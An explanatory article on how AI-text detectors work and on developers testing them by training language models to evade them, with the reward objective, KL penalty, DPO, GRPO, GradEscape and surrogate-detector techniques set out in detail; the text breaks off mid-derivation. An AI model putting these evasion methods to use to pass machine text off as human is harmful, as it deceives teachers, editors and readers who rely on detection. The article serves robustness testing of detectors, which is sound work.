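# Testing an AI-text detector by training a model to fool it

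## How AI-text detectors work and how their errors are measured

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to check essays, editors use them to check submissions, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the press is machine-written. The main commercial products are Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. A detector that does well on ordinary machine text may still fail against someone trying to evade it. One way to test this is to train a language model on the detector's output until the model's text passes as human, then measure how much of that text the detector still catches. Pangram has tested its own detector this way.

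A language model is a neural network that gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, based on the text so far. It generates text by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set by training the network on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that adjusts the weights for a particular job, such as answering questions or writing like one novelist. Developers can fine-tune a model on texts to imitate, or use preferences (as in DPO) or rewards (as in GRPO).

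### Trained classifiers and statistical detectors

Fine-tuning can also turn a language model into a detector, known as a trained classifier. Developers collect texts of known origin, have the network return a score instead of next-token probabilities, and adjust the weights until human texts score low and machine texts score high. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) describes Pangram 3.3.2 as a language model of this sort, with no hand-made measures of style. Pangram has also released a small public detector, which its *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* describes as a fine-tuned version of a general-purpose Llama model.

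If all the human training texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were essays, the network could get a perfect score just by recognising essays. Pangram therefore trains on human samples alongside machine texts that closely match them, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains. Its developers also look for human texts that the current version wrongly flags and train on those, a method called "hard-negative mining".

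Statistical detectors need no labelled examples. They use an existing language model as a measuring instrument, and what they measure is how predictable the text is to that model. The basic quantity is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens at each step. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because the model that wrote it picked likely tokens. Raw perplexity is still a poor detector, because legal boilerplate is predictable whoever wrote it, and a machine's story about an odd subject has high perplexity when measured without the prompt.

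Later methods compare the text with a baseline fitted to that same text. DetectGPT makes many slightly reworded copies and checks whether the model assigns the original a higher probability than the copies. The *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes machine text as lying mostly where the model's log probability has negative curvature, or near a local peak. Fast-DetectGPT skips the rewording, which takes a lot of computation. At each position, it compares the log probability of the actual token with the average for tokens the model might have drawn there, then adds up the differences and divides the sum by their expected spread. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

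Binoculars (*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, 2024) uses two related models. It divides the text's log perplexity under one of them by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays informative, and a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) lists GPT-Neo-2.7B as the model behind Fast-DetectGPT and two versions of Falcon-7B as the models behind Binoculars. All are small and free to download, so anyone, including an attacker, can run these detectors.

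Sources differ on how GPTZero works. The research organisation Epoch AI writes that it relies on perplexity and "burstiness", meaning how much perplexity varies across a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a neural classifier trained end to end on human and machine writing. GPTZero started out with perplexity in 2023, so Epoch AI's description may be out of date.

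### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Any of these methods can produce a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the text is certainly machine-written. Pangram instead trains recent versions of its detector to estimate how much AI contributed to a text, from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully generated, so a middling score may indicate a mixed text rather than uncertainty. With either kind of score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text as machine-written.

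Take an invented set of ten texts. The five machine-written ones score 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. The five human ones score 0.88, 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Machine texts flagged | TPR | Human texts flagged | FPR |
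|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 removes the one false positive, a human text flagged as machine-written, but the detector then misses two more machine texts. No threshold classifies all ten texts correctly, because one human text scores higher than three of the machine texts.

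AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented set, the machine text scores higher in 22 of the 25 machine–human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low FPR. Suppose that two of 100 human texts score above every machine text and the other 98 score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.98. If the FPR must be at most 1%, the detector may flag only one human text, so the threshold has to sit above the second-highest human score, where it catches no machine text. AUROC gives weight to the whole range of thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they would flag a third of human texts. Tufts and colleagues found a milder case in practice, where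 a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task caught under 20% of machine texts at a 1% FPR. They recommend reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR.

The low end of the FPR range matters because a false flag can harm the writer. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays at a 1% FPR accuses 100 innocent students, compared with one at 0.01%. Pangram's model card for version 3.3 lists reputational damage and emotional trauma among the consequences of false accusations. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI in July 2026 after Pangram flagged a 300-word passage as entirely machine-written, with high confidence. When given the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, Pangram rated it entirely human, also with high confidence.

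The chance that a flagged text is human depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector's TPR and FPR. People often confuse this chance with the FPR. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) does so when it explains Pangram's advertised FPR of 1 in 10,000. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR flags 90 machine essays and 9 human ones, so about one flag in eleven is false. If only 10 of the essays were machine-written, more than half of the flags would be false.

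### How well detectors do on undisguised text

The most detailed independent comparison is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching passages written by four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). It scored all the passages with Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on output from the much older GPT-2. The ranges below run from the best to the worst result, across every combination of genre and language model for AUROC and across the four language models for missed texts.

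| Detector | AUROC | Human texts flagged, threshold 0.5 | Machine texts missed, threshold 0.5 | Missed with FPR capped at 0.5% | Missed with FPR capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984–1.000 | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.396–0.785 | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

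GPTZero's row shows the same pattern as the invented example, but in real data. Its FPR was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which means that about 14 human passages scored near the top of the scale. That rate is within a 1% cap, but GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

OriginalityAI has a different weakness that AUROC doesn't show. Its AUROC on Claude Opus 4 text was at least 0.984 in every genre, yet under the 0.5% cap it missed 23% of that model's passages, partly because its scores ran on different scales in different genres. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. An AUROC computed within one genre doesn't reflect this difference, but it affects anyone who uses a single threshold across genres. RoBERTa missed little at a threshold of 0.5 only because it flagged nearly everything.

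Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the FPR at 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only 1% to 2% of AI-written passages. That result deserves less weight because the corpus has only 1,992 human passages. A single false flag would give an FPR of 0.05%, so the corpus is too small to confirm a lower rate.

A newer test by Epoch AI covered Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's 2026-05-11-base model and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT, and 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short, plain prompts. Pangram missed none of the machine passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate (FPR)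 could still be around 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages, which are not fully independent.

Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until the end of September 2026, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) shows version 4.1 in use by November. The Decoder reported the company's claim that version 4 raises one false alarm per 24,000 documents. Pangram also reports a miss rate of 0.34% on a test set that eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* describes as about 520,000 machine-written texts from 26 models. Pangram measured both rates on its own corpus, though a corpus that large can support claims about rare errors.

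Updates matter because a trained classifier can lag behind the models whose text it has to detect. When Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that the previous version had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written.

The open statistical methods appear to do much worse than the commercial products. Wizwand's *AI Text Detection on Creative Writing*, a benchmark table from February 2026, lists an AUROC of 0.82 for Binoculars and 0.74 for Fast-DetectGPT. Both have a TPR of 22%, compared with 92% to 97% for the three commercial detectors. A TPR means little without its threshold, so this comparison is a rough guide at best.

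Outside benchmarks, nobody knows for certain which texts are AI-written, and good detectors disagree more than their error rates would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had flagged. GPTZero rated 108 of those 500 as human and flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had cleared. Real articles often mix human and machine writing, but the benchmarks above don't include mixed texts.

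All these figures are for text that nobody has tried to disguise. A humanizer is a tool that rewrites machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human. When Jabarian and Imas put their machine passages through one such product, StealthGPT, Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a different commercial humanizer lowered Pangram's scores for machine-written versions of scientific abstracts from near 1 to near 0 and raised its miss rate above 96%.

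## What a self-attack is and why developers run one

In a self-attack, the developers of an AI-text detector test it by training a model on the detector's output to evade it. The model learns what that particular detector misses, whereas commercial humanizers are designed to get past detectors in general.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, ran this kind of attack on an open-source classifier from OpenAI, among other detectors. Their generator, Llama-2-7B, wrote two continuations for each of thousands of short prompts. The classifier scored both, and training shifted the generator towards the continuation that the classifier rated more human. A penalty for drifting from the original Llama kept the text readable. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.84 before the attack to 0.63 on the trained generator's continuations of new prompts.

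Nicks and colleagues work at Stanford and were testing other people's detectors, so this was not a self-attack, but a self-attack has the same parts:

- a detector that stays fixed throughout
- a generator whose weights change
- the detector's output, which determines what the generator learns to imitate or prefer
- a limit on how far the text may degrade
- an evaluation on prompts that the generator has not trained on

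Without the limit, the generator can succeed by writing text that nobody would want. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphraser against the MAGE detector. When evasion was the only goal, 89.5% of its rewrites passed as human at a threshold of 0.5, but they strayed too far from the originals in meaning. When the rewrites also had to stay close to the originals, 72.5% passed. The lower figure is more relevant because a student who humanizes an essay still needs it to answer the question.

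Developers also test the generator on fresh prompts because it might have learned only a few passages that the detector happens to miss. Those passages would lower the scores on its training prompts without giving an attacker anything new to use.

In *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), Pangram's researchers attacked their own detector by fine-tuning a separate model, a humanizer based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The detector only judged texts, and its weights stayed fixed. If they had changed during the attack, the result would have described a different detector from the one under test. Readers could misread the abstract on this point, because it says "We attack our own detector" and then mentions a fine-tuned model. Pangram's detector is also a fine-tuned language model, but its fine-tuning was finished before the attack began. A developer can later repair the detector by retraining it on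 texts that got through, but the retrained detector needs a new test.

### How it differs from other tests

A fixed benchmark gives every detector the same texts. The best-known one, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), contains more than six million texts, made by collecting output from 11 language models and altering it in 11 ways. The alterations include switching to British spelling, deleting articles, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and paraphrasing. Dugan and colleagues assumed an adversary with a single query and no knowledge of the detector.

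Such a benchmark lets developers compare detectors and can expose real weaknesses. Just discouraging the language models from repeating words cut detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. But the texts stay the same as detectors change, and developers can train on some of them, as Pangram did for the detector in *DAMAGE*. In a 2025 contest based on RAID, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the two best teams, Pangram and Leidos, scored 99.3% on unaltered texts and 97.7% with the attacks included. This shows that their detectors could handle 11 alterations known in advance, but an attacker who studied one of those detectors would look for a different one. RAID is also ageing, because its generators and attacks are those available in 2024, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) points out.

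RAID's paraphrases come from DIPPER, a rewriting model that Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built for *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained it to express the same content in other words, using 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. They didn't use a detector in training, yet one pass through DIPPER at its strongest setting cut DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 text from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a 1% FPR. (Wang and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that detectors filtered the training pairs.)

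A paraphraser that gets no feedback from a detector can also make text easier to detect. The same DIPPER setting raised the detection rate of another detector, RankGen, from 13.5% to 28.5%. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small general-purpose model rewrote ChatGPT answers to remove typical AI patterns. Light rewriting made the text easier to detect. On one of the two datasets, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 after a second, heavier round.

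The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a detector's feedback can help a paraphraser evade it. Plain paraphrasing got past the MAGE detector only 3% of the time, while the paraphraser trained on MAGE's scores got past it 72.5% of the time. The two preserved the original meaning about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.854 and 0.857, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some attacks use the detector's score without training a generator. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a language model suggests synonyms for words in a finished text. A search procedure then tries combinations of them, keeps the versions with the lowest detector scores and recombines those. The search has to start over for every text and takes many detector queries each time. A trained generator needs no detector queries after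 training, because what it learned is in its weights.

Shi and colleagues also searched for a prompt, consisting of an instruction and a writing sample to imitate, that led ChatGPT to write less detectable text. They found it using a small set of examples, then reused it on every new input. *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method called SICO, which repeatedly rewords the examples in a prompt and keeps the wordings that a detector rates as most human. Building one prompt cost about a dollar, and the prompts lowered the AUROC of six detectors by about 0.5 on average. Such a prompt can be reused, like a trained generator, but building it doesn't change the model's weights.

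*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes an attack closer to the boundary. While an ordinary model paraphrases a text, a detector scores the possible next tokens and steers the choice towards the most human-looking ones. The detector's signal shapes the whole text, but the model isn't trained on that signal, so it needs the detector again for the next text.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

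A self-attack trains a generator to fool a classifier, but unlike a generative adversarial network (GAN), it trains only the generator. In a GAN, a design from 2014, a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data, while a generator learns to fool it. The two networks take turns learning, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the generator's latest output.

Nicks and colleagues liken their attack to one round of generator improvement in a GAN. OpenAI had trained its classifier to tell human text from GPT-2's output, so it corresponds to the discriminator. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to score as more human on that classifier corresponds to training the generator. The process stops there because the classifier is not retrained in response.

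The researchers' own experiments resemble a GAN less closely. Their classifier had never trained on output from their generator, Llama-2, so there had been no earlier round between the two. In a separate experiment, they trained a generator twice against Originality.ai's detector, but only the generator got a second turn. RADAR, which trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other, is much closer to a real GAN.

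### Two borderline cases

An attacker who can't query the target detector may train against a surrogate instead. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in which machine-written texts have to pass as human. The team used reinforcement learning to train its generator against a detector from the previous year's contest. This is a detector-trained attack on that older detector, but used on any other detector it tests whether the attack transfers. If it doesn't, the reason may just be that the two detectors respond to different features of the text.

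The same distinction applies within a company. If Pangram trained a generator against its small public detector and tested the generator's text on its commercial one, it would own both detectors, but the generator would not have been trained on the commercial detector's verdicts.

Pangram's attack in *DAMAGE* is a harder case because the training texts came from other companies' humanizers. Pangram ran machine-written essays through those tools and kept only the rewrites that its detector classified as human. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn the original essays into those rewrites. During this filtered fine-tuning, the detector never scored the new humanizer's own output.

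It still counts as a self-attack because the detector's results determined which examples the generator learned from, whereas DIPPER's training set didn't depend on the detector. But the results give the generator little information, since each text only passes or fails, and the training doesn't reward it for finding a trick that no existing humanizer already used.

### Why developers attack their own detectors

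Developers can run their own detector as often as their computers allow, while outsiders usually have to limit how often they use it. Nicks and colleagues collected up to 30,000 pairs of texts for some of the free detectors but only 10,000 for each commercial one. *StealthRL* (2026) trained its attack on scores from two detectors and held out two others, partly to test whether the attack would work on detectors it hadn't trained against and partly because the slower detectors would have made training take much more computation.

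This advantage is limited. Nicks and colleagues found that about 10,000 queries were enough for meaningful evasion, and that this many typically cost less than $150 from the commercial detectors they studied. An outsider can easily afford that, so if a developer skips the test, someone else may run it.

There is demand for tools that evade detectors. When Masrour and colleagues surveyed 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store were humanizers. Bradley Emi, Pangram's co-founder and chief technology officer, writes that the company has to catch humanized text for people to see it as a reliable tool for academic integrity.

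An attack can also find failures that random testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. For a text detector, the equivalent might be an odd style that language models almost never produce by default. A random sample would probably not contain it, but a generator trained on the detector's scores could learn to write that way every time.

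If the developer finds such a style before release, it can retrain the detector, move the threshold or warn customers. If it finds the style only after release, teachers and editors may already have acted on wrong verdicts.

### The case for adaptive attacks

The idea that developers should test a defence against attacks designed for it comes largely from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier go wrong. The typical case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences and reported good results against standard attacks, but other researchers soon broke the defences.

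*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains one way this happened. Standard attacks calculate which small change to the image would most increase the classifier's error, make that change and repeat. Seven of the nine defences examined disrupted this calculation, so the attacks got stuck even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. With attacks that worked around the disruption, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the defences completely and one partially. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

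Drawing on this experience, Carlini and colleagues advise that a defence must withstand attacks designed specifically for it by an adversary who knows how it works. It must also withstand standard attacks, but they consider this test alone to be of "very limited utility" because those attacks were tuned to earlier defences.

By 2020 most researchers in the field had accepted this and were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the defences they examined from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively by their developers. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result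 doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, but they reported results for every defence they selected.

The principle also applies to text, although methods for images don't transfer directly because an attacker has to replace whole words instead of making small changes to pixels. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that text detectors are similarly vulnerable.

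### The developer's conflict of interest

In a self-attack, the developer controls how strong the attack is by choosing the generator, the amount of training and the limit on text quality. It also decides whether to publish the result. A weaker attack makes the detector look better, which benefits a company that sells the detector.

Developers can test their own defence too weakly without acting in bad faith. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily come to believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed. They advise switching sides completely at that point and trying as hard as possible to break it. Most developers of the 13 defences used attacks that were too weak, even though they had no product to protect, as far as Tramèr and colleagues report.

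Outside researchers have less reason to go easy on a detector, though they may have the opposite bias, since a broken detector makes for a more striking paper. Dugan and colleagues complain that authors in the field usually test detectors on datasets they made themselves, which leaves others unable to verify the claims. Involving outside researchers helps with this too.

Readers therefore have little reason to doubt a company that reports its own attack beat its detector. When a company reports that the detector survived, they need to know how hard it tried, and ideally someone outside the company should try too. Tramèr and colleagues could do this for 13 defences because the code for all of them was public or shared on request. Developers of commercial detectors generally don't give outsiders direct access to the model, so an independent attacker has to work from the detector's scores alone.

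## How a detector's score becomes a training signal

An attacker who sees nothing but a detector's scores can still train a generator on them. The usual way is to turn the score into a reward. If D(y) is the detector's score for a text y, the reward is r(y) = 1 − D(y), so a text with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1 and one with a score of 0.1 earns 0.9. Training then searches for the generator that maximizes

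average of [1 − D(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the language model before the attack, π is the same model as training changes it, and the average is over texts that π writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

This average is also over texts that π writes. It is zero when both models give every text the same probability, and it grows as π becomes more likely to write texts that the original model rarely wrote. The attacker chooses β, which sets how heavily divergence is penalised. At β = 0.1, one more unit of divergence improves the objective only if the average detector score falls by more than 0.1.

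The objective comes from the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences, where the reward is a model's estimate of how much people would like an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the answers varied and that it keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker is looking for the detector's mistakes. The attacker uses the penalty to keep the text usable, because the text can degenerate into nonsense if β is too small.

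Some detectors don't return a score between 0 and 1, so the attacker has to convert their output first. Fast-DetectGPT's score, for example, has no upper or lower limit. *StealthRL* maps it to that range with an S-shaped function, averages it with a trained classifier's score, and subtracts the average from 1. It then adds a small bonus for paraphrases that stay close to the original in meaning.

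### Why gradients stop at the words

Developers train neural networks by following gradients. For each weight, they calculate how the result would change if that weight rose slightly, then adjust all the weights in the direction that improves the result. The generator and the detector are both neural networks. If the generator produces images, developers can join the two end to end and calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the detector's score, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter.

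With text, the calculation fails when the generator picks a word. Suppose the generator gives "large" a probability of 0.60 and "big" 0.40, and draws "large". A tiny change to a weight might turn the 0.60 into 0.61, but the word is still "large", so the detector receives the same text and returns the same score. The gradient for this text is therefore zero. A larger change could switch the draw to "big", but the score would then jump, and there is no gradient at the jump.

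The average reward does change smoothly. If texts with "large" tend to score 0.9 and texts with "big" tend to score 0.4, shifting probability from one word to the other steadily lowers the average score. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, but an identity makes it possible to estimate the gradient from samples:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(y) × gradient of log π(y) ]

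The gradient of log π(y) is the direction to move the generator's weights to make the text y more likely. Calculating it requires only the generator. The detector contributes r(y), a single number for the whole text.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, treats filtered fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as variations on this idea. For each method, developers collect texts, compute the change to the model's parameters that would make each text more likely, and multiply that change by a coefficient, which is negative if the text should become less likely. The methods differ in where the texts come from and how the detector's output sets the coefficient.

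To compare them, suppose the generator writes four samples for one prompt, with detector scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

### Filtered fine-tuning

The simplest method discards the texts that the detector flags and trains the generator to imitate the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, the samples with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 stay in the training set with a coefficient of 1, and the two flagged samples get a coefficient of 0. This method needs only a yes/no output from the detector. Pangram filtered the humanizers' rewrites this way for its attack in *DAMAGE*.

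The sample that scored 0.4 counts as much as the one that scored 0.1, though it only narrowly passed, and the generator learns nothing from the flagged samples about what to avoid. A stricter threshold of 0.3 would keep only the best sample but leave fewer texts to learn from. Strong detectors make this shortage worse. If 2% of the generator's texts pass, collecting 1,000 examples takes about 50,000 samples.

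Results also depend on whether the samples come from the original model or from the generator as it improves. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two on maths problems, keeping only samples with correct answers. They did about equally well early in training, but samples from the improving model led to clearly better results later, once it differed more from the original. GRPO did better still. These results are for a small model solving maths problems, so the ranking may not hold when the training signal is a detector's score.

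### DPO on ranked pairs

DPO, the method behind the attack by Nicks and colleagues, needs to know only which of two texts the detector rates more human. For a preferred text y₁ and a rejected text y₂, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, the loss at β = 0.5 falls to about 0.41. The formula compares both probabilities with the original model's, so DPO doesn't need a separate KL penalty.

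The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the generator already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Four samples make six possible pairs. In the pair with the largest score gap, the preferred sample scores 0.1 and the other scores 0.9. But DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 would be labeled the same way, even though the detector barely distinguishes the two texts.

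A given β also restrains the generator much less in DPO on detector-ranked pairs than in the original objective, as *Humanizing the Machine* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out. The theory behind DPO assumes that a text with a higher reward wins a comparison with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). For rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, that is σ(0.8), or about 69%, so the worse text should win almost a third of the time. When a detector ranks the pair, the better text wins every time. The theory fits only if the rewards are multiplied by a large constant, which has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

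Nicks and colleagues also tried using the scores directly as rewards in general-purpose reinforcement learning, but found it worked much worse than DPO. More recent attacks have succeeded using scores directly with GRPO.

### GRPO on groups of samples

In GRPO, the generator writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the coefficient for each text depends on how its reward compares with the others. This coefficient is called the advantage:

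advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The four rewards average 0.45 and have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the advantages are about −1.09, −0.78, 0.47 and 1.41. (The standard deviation here divides by the number of samples, as in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025). Dividing by one fewer would shrink all four advantages by 13%.) Training makes the first two samples less likely and the last two more likely, with three times as much weight on the best sample as on the one that scored 0.4. A KL penalty in the loss keeps the generator close to the original model.

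Every token in a text gets the same advantage. If one stock phrase is responsible for the score of 0.9, training makes the whole text less likely, including sentences that didn't contribute to the score. Training penalizes the phrase more than the other sentences only over many samples, because the phrase keeps appearing in texts with high scores.

GRPO can make progress even when the detector flags every sample. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 are all far above any likely threshold, but they produce advantages of about −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. Because GRPO compares samples within the group, it magnifies these small differences, and the generator learns to write more like the sample with the lowest score.

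This no longer works if the detector gives only verdicts. Four flagged samples then get the same reward, so their advantages are all zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases "zero-variance prompts". If each text has a 2% chance of passing, about 85% of eight-sample groups contain no passing text. When one does pass, it has a large effect. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives a formula for rewards of 0 and 1, under which a single success among eight samples has an advantage of about 2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each.

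*StealthRL* tests an attacker who has access to detector scores. It used GRPO to train a paraphrase generator with two detectors' scores in its reward. After training, each of those detectors caught only 0.2% of the generator's paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate.

### GradEscape

*GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gets a usable gradient by giving the detector a blend of possible tokens during training instead of picking one. The first layer of a language-model detector is a table with a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Normally the detector looks up the embedding of each token in the text. GradEscape instead gives it an average of the embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the generator gives "large" a probability of 0.60 and "big" 0.40, the detector receives 60% of the embedding for "large" plus 40% of the embedding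 for "big". If the 0.60 becomes 0.61, the blend changes slightly and so does the score. The gradient can therefore run from the score back to the generator's weights.

The gradient of the detector's score carries much more information than the score itself, because it covers every position in the text and every word that the generator might have put there. The attacker needs the detector's weights to calculate it. The generator and the detector must also divide text into the same tokens, or the generator's probabilities won't match the rows of the detector's embedding table. When no suitable generator existed, Meng and colleagues built one from the same kind of language model as the detector.

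GradEscape also has a slightly different objective. Because it rewrites existing texts, it penalizes changes to the input's wording and meaning rather than the generator's drift from the original model.

One weakness is that a generator could learn to exploit the detector's response to blended words, such as one that is 60% "large" and 40% "big", and lose the benefit when it has to write actual words. In practice, GradEscape kept enough of the benefit to evade detectors that had missed under 2% of machine text before the attack. These detectors were based on the small language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT. GradEscape's rewrites usually evaded them more often than DIPPER's did at a similar level of text quality, although its generator had 139 million weights and DIPPER has 11 billion. Changing a few words was enough on one set of news articles, but GradEscape had to rewrite much more on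 a set of answers to questions.

### What each method needs from the detector

| Method | Needs from the detector | What it does with the four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | A yes/no verdict | Imitates those with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 equally, ignores the others |
| DPO | Which of two texts has the lower score | Prefers the one with 0.1 over the one with 0.9 |
| GRPO | A score, or verdicts that differ within a group | Weights them by −1.09, −0.78, 0.47 and 1.41 |
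| GradEscape | The weights and vocabulary | Doesn't need samples, because it uses the probabilities of all possible words |

Developers can use any of these methods on their own detector. A company might publish only verdicts instead of scores to hinder outsiders, but this probably won't help much. An attacker can still filter texts, or make DPO pairs from one text that passed and one that didn't. Meng and colleagues also trained surrogate detectors on only the yes/no answers to 2,000 queries, then used GradEscape on the surrogates. The resulting rewrites evaded the real detectors about 90% as well as those from an attack with full access.

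### What an ideal attack would produce

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what any of these attacks could achieve with perfect training. First, combine its two terms into one average:

average of [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

Now define a new model, π*, by reweighting the original one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

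r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Putting this into the combined average cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

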